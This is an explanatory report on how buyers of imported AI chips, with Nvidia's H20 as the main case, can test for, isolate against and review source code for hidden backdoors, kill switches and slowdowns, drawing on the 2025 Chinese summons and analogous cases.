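# Security evidence for imported AI chips: what vendors can show foreign buyers about hidden functions

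## The demand for proof and the parts of an AI chip

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Many of the most capable ones are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and buyers in most countries have to import them. A buyer can measure how fast an imported chip works but cannot easily see everything it can do. Buyers worry about hidden functions, which are things a chip or its software can do that the vendor has not disclosed and the buyer has not agreed to. For instance, a backdoor is a hidden way past a system's normal access controls, and a kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the chip remotely. Governments and companies that import chips therefore ask vendors for evidence that no such function exists. Vendors can offer several kinds of evidence, including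 test results, source code, mathematical proofs and photographs of the circuitry.

The best-known demand of this sort came from China in the summer of 2025. It concerned the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after the United States restricted exports of more advanced AI chips in late 2023.

### The H20 summons

The Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that about two weeks later, on 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. The notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), required Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material. Yicai's *China's Cyberspace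 Watchdog Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Security Risks* (2025) translates this as "relevant proof materials". The regulator did not specify what form the material should take or how much would be enough. It acted under three Chinese laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A summons under those laws is normally not a penalty, and it is a lesser step than the formal cybersecurity review that the American memory maker Micron failed in 2023.

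The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for exported advanced chips to carry tracking and location features, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. The notice contains no technical findings. It cites no test of an H20, no suspicious circuit or code, and no case in which anyone had located or disabled a Chinese customer's chip.

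Both grounds have a recognisable background. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who trained as a physicist and has designed chips, was preparing a chip-tracking bill that became the Chip Security Act. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Foster said that much of the technology for tracking chips after sale was already inside Nvidia's products, and independent technical experts agreed. This may be the source of the CAC's claim about American experts, though the notice does not identify one. If so, the CAC somewhat overstated what was reported. Foster called tracking readily available, but the same article describes the bill's other aim, stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, as technically more complex. The availability of a technology also does not show that it is present and active in the H20.

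A day after the summons, a commentary from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, demanded that Nvidia produce "convincing security proofs" to regain the market's trust, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025). The commentary carried less official weight than many headlines suggested. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, pointed out that it never ran in the printed paper. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's commentary editors, had posted it on the social media app WeChat in a chatty, personal style, and the China Media Project read it as a pressure tactic more than a formal statement from the leadership.

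Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went into more technical detail. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) reported on 10 August that the account claimed a hardware backdoor could give Nvidia's chips a "remote shutdown" function. The post, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025), describes how someone could build one. They could add a circuit to the part of the chip that manages its power and have it cut the supply after, for example, 500 hours of use. They could also alter the start-up code so that it checks the chip's location or licence and stops the chip from running if the check fails. These designs are coherent, but the post offers no evidence that Nvidia has used any of them.

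China's complaints about the H20 may not have been only about engineering. Schneider and Zhang, in *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?*, argued that different parts of the Chinese government had different reasons to complain. Security officials distrust foreign technology on principle. Industrial policy officials could steer customers towards the domestic supplier Huawei or push Nvidia's prices down, and diplomats could deny that the H20's return was an American concession that China ought to repay. This is informed speculation, but to the extent that it is right, no technical document could have settled the dispute. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August the authorities had already been discouraging companies from using the chip for weeks.

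### Nvidia's denials and the Clipper chip

Nvidia responded to the summons at once, with a spokesperson saying that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August the company published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* attributes to David Reber, the chief security officer. Later that month Jensen Huang, the chief executive, said that Nvidia had replied to the Chinese government and hoped the reply would be sufficient (Fortune, 2025).

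In the post, Reber denied the Chinese suspicion and told American policymakers not to make it come true by requiring kill switches. His main argument was that a built-in control is a single point of failure, because whoever finds it can use it, including criminals and hostile states. He accepted features like a phone's remote wipe, because the user controls them and can leave them off, but objected to controls that a manufacturer hardwires into the chip.

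Reber cited the precedent of the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency promoted from 1993. The chip encrypted communications strongly, but under a scheme called key escrow, the government kept a way to recover the keys and decrypt what users said. Researchers found flaws in the design, and the government's access put users off. Yuyuan Tantian gave much the same account in its reply, adding that the project ended in less than three years, but it drew the opposite lesson. It said Washington learned from the failure that it should arrange its backdoors quietly.

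The history gives both sides only limited support. The US government announced Clipper, so customers knew what they were refusing. The episode is good evidence that a known backdoor loses a vendor sales, which gives Nvidia equally strong reasons not to build one and not to admit to one. Yuyuan Tantian offered no example of the quiet successors it described. Reber's post mentions internal testing and "independent validation" as the right way to secure a product, but it names no validator and no report that a customer could ask to see.

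The denials also differ in what they cover. The spokesperson's sentence covers remote access and control, but not a timer that stops a chip after 500 hours, because such a timer works without anyone contacting the chip. The August post is broader. When NVIDIA announced a monitoring service in December 2025, it added that its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology", which does not address what software might do. These gaps need not imply bad faith, since press statements are not specifications, but a buyer who wants evidence first needs a more exact list of what it should rule out.

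### The layers of an accelerator

"The chip" in these exchanges is a stack of hardware and software from several makers, and almost any part of it could contain a hidden function. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed outside description of an Nvidia stack. It examines the confidential computing mode of the H100, the more powerful relative of the H20. This mode encrypts data travelling to and from the GPU so that the operator of the host machine cannot read it. Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions of the system, so the researchers had to infer much of its structure by modifying the open parts of the software, intercepting messages and comparing what they saw with Nvidia's patents.

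| Layer | What it does | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon | Performs the calculations; also contains several small processors for management and security | Nvidia designs it; contract manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan make it |
| Fuses and boot code | Hold the chip's permanent secret key and the first instructions it runs | Nvidia determines both before sale; the buyer cannot change them |
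| Signed firmware | Runs the small processors, which start up and manage the rest of the GPU | Nvidia writes and signs it; the buyer can install it but not alter it |
| Driver | Connects the GPU to the computer's operating system and applications | Nvidia writes it and publishes the source code of some parts |
| Circuit board and management controller | Supply power, store settings and let administrators manage the machine from outside the operating system | Nvidia, component suppliers and the server maker build it; the data centre's staff operate it |
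| Vendor cloud services | Confirm that a chip is genuine, supply reference data, collect monitoring data | Nvidia |

No later update can change the silicon or the fuses and boot code built into it. A malicious change to the circuitry, made during design or manufacture, is known as a hardware trojan. It has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then takes. In Yuyuan Tantian's example, the trigger is the 500th hour of use and the payload is the loss of power. The vendor is not necessarily responsible for a trojan. One Chinese commentator, drawing on remarks by Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, warned in Asia Times that someone could also plant malicious code during a chip's manufacture, packaging or testing.

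Fuses are tiny one-time switches in the silicon. During manufacture they permanently record a secret key unique to each GPU. At power-on, the chip first runs boot code stored in read-only memory. This code checks the next piece of software before letting it run. Firmware is the low-level software on the chip's own small processors. Nvidia attaches a digital signature to it, which only the holder of Nvidia's private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. On the H100, the Foundation Security Processor starts first. If the board carries a separate security chip from Microchip, that chip also checks this processor's firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then verifies the firmware of the GPU System Processor, which manages the whole device and starts another security processor, SEC2. Engineers call such a sequence a chain of trust. The component and keys at its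 start are the root of trust, and every later check depends on them being trustworthy.

This is a good design for most customers because it stops a thief or a dishonest data-centre employee from loading altered firmware. It does much less for a customer who suspects Nvidia. Each link checks whether a trusted authority signed the code, and for the firmware that runs the GPU, that authority is Nvidia. If Nvidia signed firmware containing a hidden function, it would pass every check.

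The driver is partly open to inspection. Nvidia has published the source code of its kernel modules, the part that runs inside the operating system, but the main components of CUDA, the software platform on which most AI programs for its GPUs rely, remain closed. When Gu and colleagues rated the security of six routes by which data moves between processor and GPU, they had to list CUDA's as unknown because those components are closed. Nvidia also usually bundles the firmware for the GPU System Processor with its driver releases, so a routine driver update can change the code that runs inside the chip. This makes it technically possible for an update to activate a backdoor, as Yuyuan Tantian worries.

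A GPU has control registers, small storage locations through which software reads and changes the chip's settings. Gu and colleagues read the H100's whole 16-megabyte register space in four-byte steps, about 4.2 million reads, with confidential computing switched on. Nearly all returned zero, because a firewall hides most registers in that mode. But 1,042 locations returned other values, and Nvidia has not documented what each of them is for. The researchers did not claim that any was a backdoor, but they asked Nvidia to explain them.

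The top layer of the stack consists of services on Nvidia's own computers. Software that checks whether an H100 is genuine queries one service to learn whether Nvidia has revoked the chip's certificates, and another to get the fingerprints of approved firmware. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a newer service, a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as optional. The customer installs a program that sends data about each GPU to the cloud. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. Three days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told a Senate committee that the purpose was to help detect and prevent smuggling. Fleet Intelligence is not a hidden function,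 because Nvidia has disclosed all this, but it shows that a vendor can change the terms of a disclosed function after a customer has built a business on the chips.

### Four different accusations

The word "backdoor" covered at least four separate claims in 2025, and evidence against one of them may be worthless against another.

One claim is that the chip reports its location. This doesn't require a satellite receiver. A server sends the chip a message and times the reply, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip cannot be far away. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that this method would show roughly which country a chip is in. Some of the specialists in Asia Times suggested that ordinary management software might do something similar, because every chip has a serial number. Both methods require the chip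 to have some outside connection. Nvidia's position on feasibility is unclear. Huang said in May 2025 that finding chips after sale was impossible. In November 2026 Foster said that company representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which relayed an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to that magazine's questions.

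The claim that a chip can be disabled remotely covers several mechanisms. Someone could send the chip a command, which again requires a connection. The vendor could also issue licences that expire, so that the chip stops when no renewal arrives. In that case, cutting the connection would itself cause the shutdown. A built-in timer could stop the chip without any outside contact. It is not strictly a kill switch, since nobody triggers it remotely, but the owner would still lose the use of the chip.

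Leaking data is different because the data has to leave the building. An AI chip handles valuable data, including the models themselves and whatever their users type in, and must hold it in readable form while computing. Yuyuan Tantian supposed that hardware and software would work together to leak data, with the software sending files out over an internet connection.

The remaining claim, that the chip secretly slows down, drew the least attention in 2025 and may be the hardest to disprove. Yuyuan Tantian's post mentioned start-up code that restricts performance and a power circuit that makes the chip malfunction by moving the voltage into an unstable range. A buyer would see slow training runs or frequent crashes, which also happen in healthy data centres. Only an undisclosed slowdown counts as a hidden function, so the H20's known limits do not. The same post put the H20's overall computing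 power at about 20% of the H100's, but Nvidia designed it that way to satisfy American export rules, and buyers knew this.

### Every chip or only some

Each of the four claims can concern either a vendor-wide function, which is in every unit the vendor sells, or a targeted function, which is only in units meant for a particular buyer. Vendor-wide functions are risky for the vendor because any customer or university laboratory in the world might find one, and a single discovery would damage sales everywhere. The possibility that others will examine the same chip therefore gives each buyer some protection against vendor-wide functions.

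Targeting removes most of that protection. Yuyuan Tantian argued that because almost all H20s go to China, a backdoor in that model could operate without "collateral damage" to other customers. Targeting can also be much narrower than a product line. Schneider and Zhang pointed to a Reuters report of 13 August 2025 that American officials had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of high-end chips to catch smugglers. Law enforcement added those trackers, which were not part of Nvidia's design, but they show that a government was willing to tamper with selected shipments. Firmware would make selection even easier. Every GPU already carries its own key, so a signed update could in principle behave differently on a few hundred chips out of a million and normally on the rest.

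This limits what a buyer can conclude from other people's research. Gu and colleagues tested H100s in one server, with one version of the card's start-up firmware. Even if they had found nothing odd, a Chinese customer would have learned little about the H20, and less about the H20s in its own racks.

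## What buyers can find by testing and isolating chips

A buyer that cannot rely on other people's tests can run its own. It can feed its chips any data, run them for months and record all the data that leaves the building. It usually has no access to the circuit design, the firmware's source code or the vendor's signing key, so it has to judge the chip by its behaviour. Whether a hidden function ever shows up in that behaviour depends on the function's design.

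### What a hidden function needs

A hidden function needs a payload, and nearly always a trigger that keeps the payload dormant until it is needed. Without a trigger, the chip would misbehave from the start and ordinary testing would probably catch it. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the forms a digital trigger can take. A timing trigger fires after the chip has run for a set period, a data trigger when a secret value arrives as input, and a sequence trigger when inputs arrive in a particular order.

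Timing triggers need little circuitry. At a billion clock cycles per second, a 40-bit counter runs out after about 18 minutes, and each additional bit doubles the time. A 51-bit counter would last 625 hours, long enough for the 500-hour timer that Yuyuan Tantian described. Trippel, Shin and colleagues point out in *Bomberman* that whoever plants such a timer needs no access to the chip after it leaves the factory. They also built less obvious versions. Some count only when an irregular event occurs, and others scramble the count so that it looks random. Their tool for finding these timers works on the chip's design code, which a buyer testing a finished chip does not have.

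*TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts payloads by effect into changed function, leaked information, denial of service and degraded performance. The last three match the accusations against the H20, if a location report counts as a small leak. Changed function drew less attention in 2025, but a chip that occasionally produced wrong results could spoil a long training run without anyone suspecting the hardware.

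Some hidden functions also need an outside channel to receive commands or send out data, though timers and slowdowns that start by themselves do not.

### Searching for a trigger

If the trigger is simple, a tester could set it off by brute force. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025) gives an example of a trigger that fires when an eight-bit value reads the same backwards as forwards. Sixteen of the 256 possible values do, so random inputs would hit one about once every sixteen tries. Even then the tester might not notice, because the payload only stops a small counter from resetting. Someone would have to see the errors that followed and trace them back to their source.

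Each bit added to a trigger doubles the number of values a tester may have to try. A 64-bit trigger has 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion trials a second, a tester would need about 585 years to try them all, and on average half that to find the right one.

A large buyer could split the work across ten thousand chips, which at a billion trials a second each would cover the 64-bit values in about three weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the tester knows which input the trigger monitors, that the tester can check the chip after every trial, and that all the chips share one trigger. If each chip has its own trigger, finding one doesn't help find the others, and each chip would take the full 585 years to test.

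The attacker can choose a longer trigger. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* mentions 128-bit values, and testing them all would take the same ten thousand chips about a billion billion years. It also describes a trigger made of 50 memory operations in a fixed order. Fifty different operations can be ordered in about 3 × 10^64 ways.

The chip's designers have the same problem. According to the same article, they typically simulate a design for around 10 million clock cycles per test, which a finished chip completes in a hundredth of a second. A buyer has an advantage because it can run real chips continuously at full speed. A 500-hour timer would go off within three weeks of continuous use. A three-year timer would outlast any reasonable acceptance test, but the buyer could run a few chips months ahead of the rest and treat their failure as a warning.

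### What a passed test is worth

A test can therefore show that a hidden function is present, but a pass cannot show that none exists. A pass still counts for something, and probability theory gives a rule for how much:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the buyer gave to a hidden function before the test, and the posterior odds are the odds it should give afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of this result if the chip is compromised, divided by the chance of the same result if the chip is clean.

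Suppose a buyer thinks a hidden function is 20% likely, which is odds of 0.25. A clean chip would always pass the test, and a compromised one would pass 70% of the time, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.7. After a pass, the odds are 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175, or a probability of about 15%. The test catches 30% of compromised chips, but a pass lowers the buyer's estimate by only about five percentage points.

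Repeating the same test should barely change the estimated chance of a hidden function, because a trigger that stayed dormant the first time will usually stay dormant again under the same conditions. If the second run had an independent chance of catching the function, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 11%. To lower it from 20% to 1% in one step, the buyer would need a test that catches about 96% of hidden functions.

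Randomly guessing a 64-bit trigger falls far short of that. A week of guessing at a billion tries a second has about one chance in 30,000 of finding the trigger, so finding nothing would lower the estimate only from 20% to 19.9995%.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. A security official who starts at 80% should still put the probability at about 74% after the chip passes the 70% test, while the first buyer is at 15%. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence. The 70% is also invented for the example. Nobody has a collection of known compromised AI chips on which to measure how often a test catches them, so buyers have to guess this figure as well.

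A failed test doesn't prove that a chip is compromised, because some clean chips also fail. If the test flagged 30% of compromised chips and 5% of clean ones, a failure would raise the estimated probability that the chip is compromised from 20% to 60%. That would justify taking the chip apart, but not yet making a public accusation.

### Watching and blocking the network

Because triggers are hard to guess, a buyer can often achieve more by watching for the payload or closing the channel. The usual measures address different accusations.

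| Measure | Location reporting | Remote shutdown | Data leakage | Secret slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording network traffic | Reveals unexpected contacts | Reveals licence checks and some commands | Reveals large transfers; small ones can hide | Little help |
| Blocking outbound traffic | Largely prevents it | Stops commands that depend on a reply; may set off an expiring licence | Prevents leaks except through permitted traffic | Little help |
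| Operating offline | Prevents it over the network | Stops live commands; does not stop timers | Leaves physical media and stray signals | Stops anyone switching it on live |
| Installing updates in stages | Reveals new contacts on the test machines | Catches a shutdown that starts soon after the update | Reveals new transfers on the test machines | Catches a slowdown that starts soon after the update |
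| Monitoring power and timing | Little help | Little warning | May reveal unexplained activity | The main way to find it |

The recording equipment should be outside the suspect server, because Nvidia's driver runs deep inside the operating system and could in principle hide traffic from software on the same machine. It should also record traffic on the port of the server's management controller, which has its own route to the network.

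Nvidia documents the kind of contact that such a recording would reveal. Its virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share one processor. When a customer installs the software's Windows driver, the driver contacts an Nvidia server to download and install additional components. Nvidia warns that this call "might be a security issue" and provides a setting that turns it off. If the customer deletes the setting, the calls resume. The issue was still on Nvidia's list of known issues in November 2026. A buyer could have found this behaviour by watching the network, without reading the list.

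Encryption hides the contents of a message from the buyer but not its destination, size or timing, so large leaks are hard to conceal. Sending a 100-gigabyte AI model at a steady one megabit per second, for example, would take more than nine days. But a 256-bit encryption key fits easily into a single message, and stealing it could expose far more data than the message contains.

Blocking all outbound connections except those the buyer needs is a stronger defense than monitoring traffic. But a company that sells access to an AI model still has to let the model's answers out, and a payload could hide stolen data in them. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* calls a payload that alters existing messages a "corrupter". It notes that a corrupter is harder to build than a payload that sends extra messages, because the alterations tend to break other parts of the system.

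### The Ruter bus test

A Norwegian test of electric buses illustrates what this approach can achieve. Ruter, which organises public transport in Oslo and surrounding Akershus, had more than 100 buses from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. In 2025 it tested a new Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where the rock kept out external signals. The Danish journalist Hemmer-Hansen (2026), in *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine*, identifies the site as a disused mine west of Oslo.

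Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong also had access to its bus's battery and power control system over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it inoperable. It found that the cameras on both buses had no internet connection, which ruled out suspicions that they were transmitting pictures. Experts also found weaknesses in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider fixed them.

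News headlines slightly overstated the findings. Ruter established that the manufacturer, Yutong, could reach a critical system, but it did not report that Yutong had ever used this access to stop a bus. It also said nobody could drive the buses remotely. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press report, quotes the Danish transport company Movia as saying that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is compatible with Ruter's finding if "control" means driving, since cutting a bus's power does not require steering it.

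Yutong's reply is harder to reconcile with Ruter's finding of a connection to the battery and power controls. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports that the company called remote control technically impossible. Yutong said it sends updates only with the operator's approval, and that they affect comfort, the interface and diagnostics but not the vehicle's control systems. Both statements could be true if Yutong has more access than its policy allows it to use. Because a policy can change, a buyer worried about a future crisis should give more weight to the access.

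The test succeeded partly because the bus was simple. Ruter found only one route between the outside world and the bus's critical functions, which it could close by removing the SIM card. It also began to delay incoming signals so staff could inspect updates before they reached the bus, and it planned firewalls and stricter purchasing requirements. Ruter expected the next generation of buses to be more integrated and harder to secure.

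Debate continued in Norway after the finding. In September 2026, Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) argued in *ITS Norway mener* that adding or removing one SIM card would not solve the security problem. Tjomsland works at the University of South-Eastern Norway, whose advisers had presented the test's findings. Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) reported that the government was by then consulting on security guidance for public bus buyers and on an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security requires it.

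An AI chip is in some ways easier to isolate than a bus, because it normally reaches the outside world through its server, so the data centre already controls the equivalent of the bus's SIM card. But many AI data centres depend on a connection to the manufacturer and a stream of outside data, and a bus can run without either.

### Does isolation prevent a remote shutdown?

Some sceptics of China's accusation argued that isolation makes a kill switch pointless. In a blog comment on Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a reader named Clive Robinson wrote that a shutdown command has to arrive by radio or wire, and that a military data centre can block both. The argument is sound for commands sent at the moment of attack, but not for a chip that can stop without receiving a command.

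Regular restarts offer some protection against a hidden function triggered by a built-in timer, because a simple counter loses its value when the power goes off. Restarting every week would keep a 500-hour counter from finishing. This does not work if the chip saves the count in permanent memory. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* considers that unlikely for most circuits, since permanent memory would look out of place in them, but makes an exception for components that need it anyway. A GPU has fuses and stored settings, so a buyer cannot rule this out. Moving the server's clock forward might expose a timer that checks the date, but it would not affect a counter inside the chip.

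If a chip's permission to run expires unless renewed, isolating the chip can disable it. Robinson conceded that a chip could require regular "stay alive" messages, but thought such a scheme would be "as obvious as a punch on the nose". Another commenter replied that the chip could fail quietly a few years after losing contact. A buyer can test for a quick shutdown by isolating a few chips before it depends on them, but it cannot easily rule out a failure years later.

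Some of Nvidia's virtual GPU and workstation products slow down if they have not obtained a licence within 20 minutes of starting, and CUDA stops working after 24 hours, according to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*. Customers can run their own licence server, so the products do not necessarily need a connection to Nvidia. However, NVIDIA's *Default client configuration token folder missing on Windows client VMs* describes a fault in which machines cut off from the internet fail to get a licence because they lack certain security certificates. These products are mainly for virtual desktops and workstations, and their terms are public, so they are not evidence of a timer in the H20. They do show that it is routine engineering to make a GPU's main software stop after a day without permission.

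Triggers hidden in data can also get around isolation. An AI developer may bring billions of web pages to an isolated machine on disks, and an attacker could have put the trigger's secret value on some of them. A 128-bit value is only as long as 16 characters of plain text. Trippel and colleagues say data triggers cannot target machines cut off from outside networks, because the attacker has to deliver the value after the chip is in use. That is reasonable for a computer whose owner chooses every input, but less so for one that takes in web pages in bulk.

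The attack would still be difficult because the attacker would have to predict what the chip receives. Before text reaches the GPU, software usually splits it into short pieces, replaces each piece with a number and shuffles the documents. Predicting the result is easier if the developer uses a well-known public method for splitting text, and much harder if it uses its own.

A buyer can also scramble the inputs. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* gives the example of a circuit that squares numbers. To square x, the user picks a random number y, has the circuit square xy, and divides the result by y². This gives the correct answer without sending x to the circuit, and an attacker who cannot predict y cannot deliver the trigger. In the same paper, adding such protections to a small microcontroller increased its area by less than 8%.

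The buyer of a finished GPU cannot add circuits, but it could similarly scramble data in software. AI models rely heavily on matrix multiplication, and the software could multiply a matrix by a random factor beforehand, then divide the result by the same factor. Many steps between the multiplications do not allow this, so the software would have to unscramble the numbers repeatedly, which would slow the computation somewhat. Scrambling also does not protect against timers or firmware code that acts on other information.

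The third weakness is updates, which the buyer brings in itself. Refusing them means missing security fixes, which Nvidia delivers through its driver releases, as NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Software R535 for Microsoft Windows Server Release Notes* illustrate. Besides adding new code, an update could carry the secret value that activates a payload already present. The buyer can install an update on a few machines and watch them for some weeks before extending it to the rest. This staged installation catches functions that act quickly on any machine, but an attacker could defeat it with a delay longer than the trial, or with code that acts only when it detects thousands of connected chips.

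Isolation still gives substantial protection to a buyer that fears a foreign government. It prevents an attacker from shutting chips down on demand, for instance on the first day of a conflict, and leaves them dependent on timers set years ahead or data that may never reach the chip. It also blocks most leaks and location checks. However, companies that rent out computing can't fully isolate their chips because customers have to connect to them. Nvidia's plan to require Fleet Intelligence at neoclouds outside the United States would also rule out full isolation there.

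### Monitoring power and speed

A buyer can also look for signs of unexpected activity in a chip's power use, temperature and timing. Engineers call these side channels, because they reveal something about a calculation without being part of its output. The usual method needs a golden reference, a chip or design the tester trusts to be clean. The tester records how the reference behaves and looks for differences in other chips.

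Hidden functions are harder to detect because a chip's power use and temperature also vary in normal operation. *Hot Pixels* (2023) reports that an AMD graphics card running the same kind of work on different data drew between 97.5 and 98.1 watts, depending on how many of the bits were ones, and its temperature changed by about 0.3 °C. Power use also varied with the data on Nvidia's RTX 3060. A dormant 51-bit counter on a chip with tens of billions of transistors would draw far less power than these differences. Power monitoring is therefore more likely to detect an active payload than a dormant trigger.

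*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) presents a more precise method for monitoring Nvidia GPUs as they run. The method divides programs into short segments, records the normal pattern of each, and inserts markers to show where each segment begins and ends. The monitor then compares measures such as instruction and memory-operation counts with the recorded patterns. On two GPUs, a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060, it detected four kinds of attack, including deliberate slowdowns. In the best controlled cases, it caught every attack and raised no false alarms.

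A data centre is much less controlled. With 10,000 chips, a false alarm rate of 1% per chip per day would produce about 100 alarms daily. A bigger problem for a buyer that suspects the vendor is that ShadowScope relies on the GPU's own performance counters being accurate. That is reasonable for detecting an outside user attacking someone else's program, which is what it was designed to do, but if Nvidia had planted the function, it could have altered the counters as well. The buyer would have to rely more on external power meters and clocks, which show less detail.

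A buyer can check a chip's overall speed with an external clock. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending a GPU puzzles that take a predictable time to solve. Some are large matrix multiplications, and others are long chains of squaring operations that must run one after another. The puzzles are meant to measure how heavily a GPU is in use, but a buyer could use similar ones to look for lost performance by comparing the results with the vendor's specifications, with other chips and with the same chip a month earlier. This would quickly reveal a slowdown that affects all work, but not one that affects only certain work, a feature Nvidia has already included in some graphics cards it sold.

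### Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter

In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which means earning it by repeating a calculation as fast as possible. In February Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect specific features of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about 50%. Nvidia launched a separate line of products for professional miners at the same time.

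The limiter affected only a narrow kind of work, so games and mining for some other cryptocurrencies ran normally. In March an image circulated that seemed to show a card with the limiter removed, but PC Gamer's *Nvidia's unhackable GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reported that the card had been mining Conflux, which Nvidia did not restrict. A buyer who had tested the card only with games or standard benchmarks would not have found the limiter.

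Nvidia built the limiter into several layers. A spokesman described "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon and the BIOS" (the card's firmware), according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060 mining limiter has an embarrassingly easy workaround* (2021). Nvidia itself caused the first serious breach when it sent developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiting code (Smith, 2021, *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*). The card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, so Nvidia could remove it from its website but could not stop people from sharing it. Some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the card's connection to the computer.

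One signed driver changed the behaviour of cards that customers already owned. It removed a restriction, but a vendor could use the same mechanism to add one.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that the boxes and shop listings would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", and that cards already sold would keep their full speed. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reported that the mining company NiceHash recovered about 70% of full performance in August 2021 and 100% on most of the affected cards in May 2022. A separate team confirmed the full unlock.

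Nvidia announced the RTX 3060's limiter before the card went on sale, so it was not a hidden function. But it shows that a GPU vendor can detect a particular workload and slow it without slowing others. This makes the accusation of a secret slowdown in the H20 technically plausible, though it is not evidence that the H20 has one.

Miners could also measure the effect unusually easily, because they knew which calculation Nvidia had targeted, could compare their speed with that of unrestricted cards, and were running at half that speed. A company training an AI model may have no unrestricted chip to compare with, and it could easily blame a 3% loss on its own software or cooling. Its best option is to time the real workload as well as standard benchmarks, then run the same calculation in a rearranged form. If the rearranged version does the same amount of work but consistently finishes faster,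 the chip or its driver may be treating the original differently. Ordinary software optimisation can also cause such a gap, so the buyer would still have to find the cause.

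## Letting buyers read the source code and chip design

Reading a chip's design can reveal hidden functions that testing would almost never set off. If a function is triggered by a secret 64-bit value, a buyer that can only watch the chip run may have to guess the value, while one that can read the design may see the circuit that checks for it. This works only if the reviewers understand what they read and the installed chip was made from that design.

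### How a supervised review works

A full review of an AI chip would cover several layers. The driver's source code shows what the software on the host computer sends to the chip and over the network. The firmware's source code would show any licence checks, timers or speed limits, and the boot code would show whose signatures the chip accepts. The register-transfer level (RTL) code, the human-readable hardware code from which engineers generate the circuits, would show hardware triggers, such as a counter with no obvious purpose.

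Vendors rarely hand over such material, but they usually let the customer read it under supervision. The American network equipment maker Cisco has run a Transparency Service Center since 2016. Under the procedure described in Cisco (2020), the customer applies through its Cisco sales contact, and Cisco checks whether the visit needs a US export licence. A licence can take three months or more, and Cisco typically needs another two months to approve the request and prepare the visit. The customer then pays a fee and travels to a secure site in the United States or Switzerland, where a Cisco technical lead attends every session.

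Cisco lets visitors inspect and test source code, firmware and hardware, but only for products already on sale. Visitors may not bring electronic devices into the room. They may bring their own analysis software but must leave it behind, which is awkward for a security agency because the tools reveal what it knows how to look for. The contract also requires visitors to tell Cisco about any vulnerability they find.

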